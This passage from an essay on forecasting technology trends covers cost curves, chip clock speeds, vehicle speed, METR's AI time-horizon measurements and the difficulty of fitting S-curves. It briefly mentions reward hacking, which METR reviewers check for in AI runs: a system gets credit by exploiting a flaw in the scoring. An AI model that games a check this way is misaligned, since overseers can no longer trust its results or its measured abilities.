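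These four studies overlap too much to count as separate confirmations, because J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all of them and they rely largely on one collection, the Performance Curve Database. Alberth (2008), an earlier test, found that Wright's law performed far better than a simple time trend, a result that none of the four studies found.

### Which technologies reach the data

Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures in a constant unit. That rule leaves out products that failed too early to have ten years of production figures. It also leaves out trends that have no unit cost, such as vehicle speed.

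Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They tested for improvement over the whole series, including the years the hindcasts were meant to forecast. A technology whose costs fell for a decade and then climbed back could therefore be excluded, along with its failed forecasts.

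The selection matters because steady improvement is unusual. Way and colleagues find that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, because better mining has only kept pace with the loss of the easiest seams. The hindcasts therefore support the claim that a technology that has been improving steadily will probably keep doing so for about ten years, at a rate known only roughly, but not that technologies in general improve exponentially.

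Farmer and Lafond repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies, and the forecast errors grew in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few products, but this test can't show how technologies missing from the collection would have affected it. Farmer and Lafond also argue that flaws in the data, such as television records that tracked price but not improvements in quality, make the forecasts look worse than they would with better data.

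The mix of products is also unlike AI. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and many of those series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Only five technologies got cheaper by more than about 12 percent a year. The table shows average rates from their data.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
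| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Memory chips | −36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Doubled in about 5 years |

Even at their long-run pace, AI time horizons have doubled every seven months, faster than any of these costs halved. The comparison is loose because task length and cost per unit are different quantities. But Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the most erratic, with yearly shocks about three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. If AI is similar, forecasts of AI progress need wider margins of error than forecasts for solar power or chemicals.

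### Transistor counts and clock speeds

Two trends in computer chips looked identical for 30 years and then diverged. Intel (2003) calculated that the number of transistors on a chip and its clock speed (how many cycles it runs each second) both rose about 20,000-fold from the company's first microprocessor in 1971 to its Pentium 4. That is 39 percent a year for each. No statistical test on those two growth rates could have shown which would last.

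In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) describes a forecast of both quantities that he and colleagues at Intel published in 1989, which extended 20 years of trends to 2000. He then made a new forecast of both for 2010.

| Forecast | Transistors forecast | Transistors achieved | Clock speed forecast | Clock speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, for 2000 | 50 million | 42 million | Over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
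| 2001, for 2010 | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 20–30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |

The 2010 results are for Intel's leading desktop chip of that year, the Core i7-980X. Both transistor forecasts were within 20 percent of the actual count. The 1989 clock speed forecast was about six times too low, and the 2001 forecast was six to nine times too high.

Clock speeds had risen because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, now called Dennard scaling. A transistor that switches on and off uses power of about

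P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 times their old values:

- C falls to 0.7 of its old value.
- V² falls to 0.49.
- f can rise by a factor of about 1.4, because smaller transistors switch faster.
- Power per transistor therefore falls to about 0.49, and so does the area each one takes up.

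Because the power per square millimetre stayed the same, each generation of chips could have twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, without getting any hotter.

The scheme depended on continuing to lower the voltage, which became impossible. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a certain threshold voltage, so a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to keep the switch fast. But some current leaks through even when the switch is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.06 to 0.1 volts taken off the threshold. This follows from the thermal energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor.

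In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the design group for the industry's official roadmap, reported that voltage was falling to only 0.85 of its old value per generation, instead of 0.7. With the other terms in the power equation scaling as before, power per square millimetre grows by a factor of about 1.5 each generation. Designers had also been doubling clock speeds each generation, getting half of the gain from smaller transistors and half from doing less work in each cycle. At that pace, power per square millimetre doubles each generation. Kahng added that designers were close to the least work a cycle can usefully do, and concluded that clock speeds could not keep doubling.

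People in the industry knew about the power problem when they made their forecasts. Gelsinger's 2001 paper contains both the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz and a chart of power use rising to impractical levels by 2008. The Register (2001) reported that he said at the conference that no one "wants to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane". A year later he still expected a 30 GHz desktop processor by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* records an Intel forecast of 10 GHz by 2005, at under one volt.

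ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) made the same mistake more cautiously, forecasting clock speeds of 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Its tables also allowed the leakage of fast transistors to rise a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016. By 2007 the roadmap assumed that a chip could use no more than about 120 watts, and it had cut its forecast for that year to 4.7 GHz, with slow growth afterwards.

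Forecasts of this kind can later be mistaken for evidence. According to its source notes, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot* draws on measured prices and speeds for 1976 to 1999 and on the roadmap's forecasts for 2001 to 2016. A reader who saw only the line would have thought the trend had 16 more years of support than it had.

Planning is one reason transistor counts stayed on trend. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap, which laid out for makers of lithography machines, materials and test equipment what the industry would need and when. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions, and chip companies used its figures as targets to beat. Gelsinger called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the industry missed the same roadmap's targets for clock speeds, because coordination could only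 help it reach goals that physics allowed, and voltages would not fall.

Transistor counts also kept growing because engineers could replace the method behind the growth. ITRS (2011) reported that simply shrinking transistors had led to unacceptable leakage, and that manufacturers had turned to new gate materials and to transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip. Its successor, IRDS (2016), projected that ordinary shrinking would end around 2024 and that designers would build upwards in layers instead. Designers used the extra transistors for more processor cores, an option Gelsinger had recommended in 2001. The counts kept rising but no longer brought faster clocks, so anyone who used them to forecast the speed of a single program would have been wrong even if they had forecast the counts correctly.

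### Travel speed

In 1961 the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plotted the top speed of human vehicles since 30,000 BC. People could walk at 4 miles an hour and ride horses at about 30. Trains reached 128 by 1905, and aircraft reached twice the speed of sound by 1952. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too conservative.

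There was some reason to trust curves like his. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 and predicted from it that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957. Sputnik did so that October. By contrast, when *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion in early 1958, it predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin got there in April 1961.

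Stine also saw that the top speed of each type of vehicle had risen quickly and then levelled off at a practical limit. The overall curve kept rising only because a new type had always arrived in time. Most of its recent steepness came from the move from aircraft to rockets. By his dates, top speed doubled about every 14 years between the train of 1905 and the aircraft of 1952, then rose more than 13-fold in nine years, a doubling every 2.4 years. Extending the curve meant assuming that other inventions as large as the rocket would keep arriving, at ever shorter intervals. Stine admitted that he had no idea what they would be.

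The astronauts of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, only 1.4 times Gagarin's speed, and nobody went faster in the following 50 years. The writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, shows a later version of the chart, in which two centuries of steady growth end in a plateau.

The physics of rockets explains much of this. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. The best chemical fuels in use give an exhaust speed of about 10,000 miles an hour, so every extra 10,000 miles an hour of final speed multiplies the launch mass by about 2.7. Going faster therefore gets exponentially more expensive. The other cause was that the United States, the main customer, cut NASA's budget soon after the Moon landings, as Carlini's example shows.

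Stine's other curves had the same weakness. One implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and another that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. When the writer Damien Broderick (1996) asked him about these predictions, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

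## Exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do

Stine's speed curve kept rising only while inventors kept supplying new kinds of vehicle. METR's chart of time horizons, the most cited curve in AI, has also risen through several changes of technique. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the chart the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that a Google DeepMind engineer called it many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

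### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation gets from a pile of software tasks to a doubling time:

1. Time people on each task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
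2. Run the AI system on the same tasks, six times each. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a system gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. Fit the logistic equation given earlier to the system's results and read off its time horizon, the length at which success is 50 percent likely.
4. Plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line through the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

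Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about an hour. Task length doubles twice between the two, while the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling halves the odds. On the fitted curve, the model therefore succeeds at about half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks, a fifth of four-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks.

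A 50 percent success rate can be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also warns against reading too much into the units. Its contractors don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need less time. The tasks also have to be single pieces of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

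### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

METR has published three main estimates of the pace. The table puts them in months, with the January 2026 figures converted from days.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original set, 170 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Original set, 170 | Since 2023 | 5.4 months |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set, 228 | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
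| January 2026 | Enlarged set, 228 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set, 228 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | New set with longer tasks | Recent models | 3.6 months |

The leading model had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been a little over seven hours twenty months later. Kinniment and colleagues found public models with horizons of up to 27 hours by then. At the original pace, horizons would not have reached 27 hours until about the end of 2027. When Kwa and colleagues published the first trend, they predicted that within five years AI agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A 27-hour task is more than three working days, so the part of the forecast about tasks that take days came true early, at least for tasks as clearly specified as METR's.

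Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given 47 hours. The two doubling times don't have to agree, because the 3.6 months comes from the slope of a line through several models on the new tasks, while the one-hour figure comes from the old tasks.

Changing the tasks can change the slope even when the models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the enlarged set in January 2026, gives both old and new horizons for several models:

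| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between them | 16-fold | 59-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The GPT-4 figures also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. In that range, a small change in the tasks can shift the estimated horizon a lot.

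The slopes for recent years also depend on very few models. METR's fit to the enlarged task set used only 11 record-setting models, all released since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit to the original tasks for the whole period since 2024 gave 109 days, shorter than either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, about a third of a doubling.

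METR makes a good but limited case for choosing an exponential over other curves. On models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the data wildly change the estimated ceiling when the curve is fitted to its early part. This is a sound reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling would also look exponential.

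### Scoring a forecast across two sets of tasks

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a useful test of extrapolation because it included a range. Her median for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

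Taken at face value, the 27-hour horizon in METR's November update is close to her January median and far below her March guess. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours would become about 35 by the end of December, still inside her January range. On that reading, her January forecast was about right, and she was wrong to retract it as much too conservative.

But METR had changed the tasks in between. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set Cotra was making forecasts for, so that set could not have tested either number. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

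Growth from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 27 hours in November would be only 1.2 doublings in about nine and a half months, or one every eight months. That is slower than METR's original trend and less than half as fast as the pace METR measured within the new set. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 went down to 5.3 hours, and starting from there gives a doubling every four months, which nearly removes the conflict. Scoring Cotra's forecasts properly would require the horizons of the same models on both sets of tasks.

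Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well, and they almost always have to divide one that takes several person-years. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply with little change in its ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

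### What might be driving the growth

The simplest possible explanation is growth in computing power. The length of tasks AI can do has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year, and the computing power used to train leading models has historically grown by three to four times a year. If task length depends on computing power, it will keep growing exponentially for as long as companies keep multiplying their spending on chips. The trend would then depend on budgets, as NASA's achievements did in the 1960s.

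Time horizons began growing faster in 2024, at about tenfold a year, without a matching jump in total training compute, so computing power alone doesn't explain the speedup. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies began using it heavily for reasoning and coding at about that time. It had previously taken up a tiny share of their computing power, so they could increase that share many times over without using much more in total.

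This explanation implies a slowdown, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. In early 2026, after METR had released its enlarged set of tasks, a contributor to LessWrong used this argument to forecast that the pace would slow during 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The forecast also allowed that AI might become useful enough in research to speed progress up further. The contributor put the doubling time at about 3.5 months when making the forecast, and METR put it at 3.6 months in November. The change of tasks makes a small slowdown hard to rule out, but a return towards seven months had not begun by then. The forecast for 2027 has not yet been tested.

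Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not produce sudden leaps. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and training much larger models. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite the increase in reinforcement learning.

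AI systems that help to build their successors could also keep the pace up after the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that this has begun. These mechanisms can all operate at once, but they lead to different forecasts. The recent pace should fade within a year or two if it comes from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, but it may not fade if it comes from AI research done by AI.

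### The computing trend that slowed

An earlier exponential trend in AI shows what happens to a forecast when part of the growth comes from catching up. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later gathered data on many more systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000. Computing power kept growing exponentially, so OpenAI had the right type of curve, but the growth rate it found did not last.

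Much of the growth in training compute between 2012 and 2017 came from changes that a developer can make only once. Researchers typically trained a model on one or a few graphics chips at the start of the period, and the largest projects used hundreds or more by the end. Once a project uses a large share of the chips its owner can afford, it can grow only if the owner spends more or better chips become available. The proposed explanation that reinforcement learning sped up the recent growth in time horizons follows the same pattern, in which compute for reinforcement learning grows quickly from a small base and then only as fast as the budget. OpenAI's trend covered about five years of data before it slowed, while the recent fast growth in time horizons began only in 2024.

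### From test tasks to real work

Even a correct forecast of METR's time horizons would cover only tasks whose results a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. For its November update, METR added tasks that need judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

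Reinforcement learning, which drove the recent growth, would lead one to expect this weakness because it needs a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. That signal is easy to provide for code and mathematics but hard to provide for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move towards them. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so progress on them may only be delayed.

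METR had seen signs of the gap before. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and in later work they did substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

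The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and Naam compares these data with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. The forecasters start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, and convert that number into a METR-style horizon. Comparing the same models at 80 percent success gives the earlier ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Using an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September raises the ratios to 133 and 177, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes inside the companies.

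The 26.7 hours looks too high, even as a forecast of METR's own results. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. If they are still a quarter as long, as they were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27 hours at 50 percent would be about seven hours at 80 percent, which is about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The larger ratio therefore comes partly from the conversion between the index and the horizon, but a ratio of several tens remains.

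A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work inside companies would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR extrapolations or the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 scenario. If he is right, no fixed delay can convert benchmark horizons into horizons for real work, and METR's doubling time is a poor guide to how fast AI is becoming more useful at work. But four months at one company is little data for estimating a growth rate.

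Naam lists three replies to his argument, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. The overshoot on METR's own tasks gives that reply some support, but it can't account for most of the gap.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that some of the tasks inside companies are impossible, which could matter a lot at 80 percent success. Suppose nobody can do 15 percent of the tasks, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, a model must then succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, the model's 80 percent horizon is four times shorter, although the model is just as capable. With 20 percent of tasks impossible, the model could not reach 80 percent at any length. The 50 percent horizon is much less sensitive, shrinking by a factor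 of only about 1.4 with 15 percent impossible, so a comparison at 50 percent would show how much of the gap comes from impossible tasks.

The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the difference between Naam's ratios for the strongest model and those for matched models, but not the matched ratios themselves, which already compare each company's model with its own benchmark estimate. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published internal figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

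## S-curves and the problem of dating a plateau

Exponential growth that uses up a limited supply eventually levels off. Bacteria in a dish double at regular intervals until they run out of food or space, and the world's stock of AI chips cannot outgrow its supply of electricity. Sceptics often respond to charts of rising time horizons by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, so AI will soon level off. They need a separate argument for "soon", because a curve that must level off could do so at twice today's value or at a million times it.

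*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to supply that argument. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five limits: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slow pace of real-world experiments and the unpredictability of the world. The author expects these limits to take hold within about a factor of ten of the level of human knowledge, and argues that any one of them is enough to stop exponential growth.

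A single limit rules out endless exponential growth, but developers can sometimes work around it for years. The post gives the shortage of good text as a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies have since trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs less new text, and time horizons have grown faster. One commenter agreed with the post that progress would follow an S-curve but disagreed about the ceiling, expecting it to be far above human level because people learn from much less data than AI models do and neurons fire far more slowly than computer chips run.

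### What a date implies about the ceiling

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling K. A quantity that follows the curve and is now at x reaches that point after log₂((K − x)/x) doubling times, measured at the curve's early growth rate. The table applies this formula to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and assumes that horizons would double every 3.6 months if nothing slowed them.

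| Ceiling on the time horizon | Date of the inflection point |
|---|---|
| 54 hours, just over a working week | November 2026 |
| 167 hours, a working month | August 2027 |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | Autumn 2028 |
| 80,000 hours, a working life | May 2030 |

Raising the ceiling about 1,500-fold delays the inflection by only three and a half years, so a small change in the predicted date implies a large change in the ceiling. On these assumptions, anyone who expects the inflection by the end of 2027 must also expect the horizon never to exceed about 380 hours, or nine and a half working weeks. Few people who say that AI will level off soon defend a ceiling that low.

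### Why early data hide the ceiling

A logistic quantity x grows at the rate rx − (r/K)x². The first term drives the growth, and the second, the damping term, slows it. Fitting a logistic curve means estimating the strength of the damping term, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that this term may be invisible in early data.

The most direct sign of damping is a lengthening doubling time. A quantity that would otherwise double every 3.6 months takes 4 months at a tenth of its ceiling, 4.8 months at a quarter and 7.2 months at half. ErnestScribbler found shifts of up to 10 percent in METR's doubling time, which are enough to hide a ceiling ten times today's horizon. Changes in the underlying growth rate r can hide a nearer ceiling. If r doubled while a quantity climbed to half its ceiling, the observed doubling time would not change. The growth rate of time horizons has roughly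 doubled since METR's first estimate.

The mathematician John D. Cook tried estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from simulated data in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He took 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, added small random errors, and had standard software estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch of data.

| Highest point the data could reach | Estimates of the ceiling (true value 1) |
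|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | None, because the software found no solution |
| 50% | None, for the same reason |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even with data running up to 88 percent of the ceiling, some estimates were 70 percent too high. Sampling more points did not fix the fits that had failed. The errors in Cook's data were the same size everywhere, so they swamped the lowest points, and errors proportional to the measurements would make fitting easier. But a commenter who used 10,000 early points and a more forgiving statistical technique still could not determine the ceiling, although the growth rate came out close to its true value. This is because a higher ceiling with a later inflection gives almost the same early curve.

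Cook also knew that his data came from a logistic curve, which no forecaster knows. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) concluded that such curves predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection to after it, however well they match the past. When people fit them without such data, the ceiling tends to come out at about twice the latest value. This is partly because a logistic curve is straightest around its inflection, where it reaches half its ceiling. If the last few points lie roughly on a straight line, the best fit puts the inflection there and the ceiling at about double. A fitted ceiling of about twice today's value is therefore weak evidence that growth is ending.

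### A plateau dated to June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani published the best-known S-curve for AI in February 2026. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled the leading ones of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Ge and colleagues noted that recent progress lay on the straight part of the curve.

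The fit used the raw horizons, so it depended mainly on the eight models released from September 2024 onwards. A logistic curve fitted to eight points on a nearly straight line puts its inflection near the present.

The paper's curve implies a ceiling of twice its value at the inflection, though the paper doesn't give one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the leading models on either side of the inflection in early June as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). The value at the inflection was therefore about 1 hour 43 minutes, which puts the ceiling near 3.4 hours.

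AI had probably passed that ceiling before the paper came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, and Cotra gives its horizon as about five hours. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR measured that horizon on its enlarged set of tasks, where GPT-5's horizon was 55 percent longer, so the ceiling has to be raised to about 5.3 hours for a fair comparison. The bottom of the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 is also 5.3 hours. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is about five times the adjusted ceiling, on tasks that METR made harder.

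Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which treats a system's horizon h as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds, and the two γ's are fitted constants. In the preferred version, each ability follows its own logistic curve. The fit puts the inflection for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November, so this plateau has not arrived by its predicted date either.

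How far this counts against the paper depends on its purpose. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, nevertheless gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. That is a little harsh given their disclaimer, although they did publish dates and call a plateau highly plausible.

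Ge and colleagues' claim that past data cannot settle the shape of the curve has held up, and Moss later reached the same conclusion by a fairer method. The reasoning behind Ge and colleagues' second model has also held up. If ability is the product of several technologies, each on its own logistic curve with the same early growth rate r, the product grows at about k × r while k of them are still far below their ceilings. Each technology that levels off lowers the growth rate by r, and growth stops when the last one levels off. Steady exponential growth then requires new technologies to replace the exhausted ones, as new vehicles did on Stine's speed chart. Ge and colleagues conclude that someone who extends METR's trend is predicting further breakthroughs, and that judging whether to expect them requires knowledge of the field.

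The word "breakthroughs" may make the requirement sound harder to meet than it is. In this model, growth also stays exponential if modest improvements keep arriving as older ones run out. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, so if the model is right, new sources of growth have recently been arriving faster than old ones were running out.

### Four forecasts that growth or decline would turn

Alexander's other two examples are official projections that repeatedly showed a trend bending too early. For years the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed new solar installations levelling off almost at once, while actual installations kept growing at much the same rate. The 2009 edition projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, and the world passed that in 2016. The agency says these figures are scenarios based on government policies, not predictions,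 but many readers used them as predictions. Nothing about solar panels or the demand for them implied that growth would stop in the year of publication.

The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates. For many countries with falling fertility, it projected that the decline would slow or reverse from about the year of the forecast, but the decline continued. The UN's method assumes that very low fertility eventually recovers towards a long-run average. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, but that floor is much too low to help predict when a decline will end. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 before rising slightly, and Alexander notes that Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

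M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a far better forecast for American oil in 1956 because his estimate of the ceiling did not come from the curve. He reasoned that yearly output must start and end at zero, and that the area under the curve must equal all the oil ever extracted. If the total extracted follows an S-curve, yearly output is a bell curve that peaks when half the oil has been extracted. Companies had extracted about 50 billion barrels by 1956. With 150 billion barrels recoverable in all, output would peak in about 1965, and with 200 billion, in about 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years, and the table of time horizons shows the same insensitivity to the ceiling.

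U.S. oil output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing let companies extract oil from shale, which the estimates behind Hubbert's 1956 forecast had left out. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's ceiling was an estimate of how much oil companies could recover with the methods known at the time, and his forecast held roughly until new methods came into wide use.

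In spring 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, forecast Covid deaths by fitting total deaths with an S-curve in which daily deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve. It used places that had already passed their peak, such as Wuhan, to judge when the peak would come elsewhere. In early April it forecast about 60,000 American deaths by 4 August. The country passed 60,000 before the end of April, and in early May the IHME changed its method and more than doubled the forecast. By 4 August the actual total was above 150,000.

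The symmetry had no mechanism behind it. Before restrictions, each infected person might pass the virus to 2.5 others, so cases double in about three quarters of a generation of infection. If restrictions cut that number to 0.8, cases take about three generations to halve. An outbreak can therefore fall four times as slowly as it rose, and most of the deaths can come after the peak. The IHME was roughly right that restrictions would cause a peak, but data from before the peak could not show how fast deaths would fall after it.

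### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Hubbert had an estimate of the total supply of oil. For trends that nobody understands well enough to estimate a limit, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has lasted. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, seven years ago, so by this rule it would last about seven more years.

The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted t years, its whole life is t/f, and the chance that it ends within the next y years is

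y / (t + y)

For t = 7 and y = 2, the formula gives 2/9, Alexander's figure of 22 percent. The chance reaches one half at y = t, so "as long again" is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to extremely long lives. The middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from about four months to 133 years, so the rule gives a sensible default but almost no precision.

The answer also depends on when the trend began, which someone has to decide:

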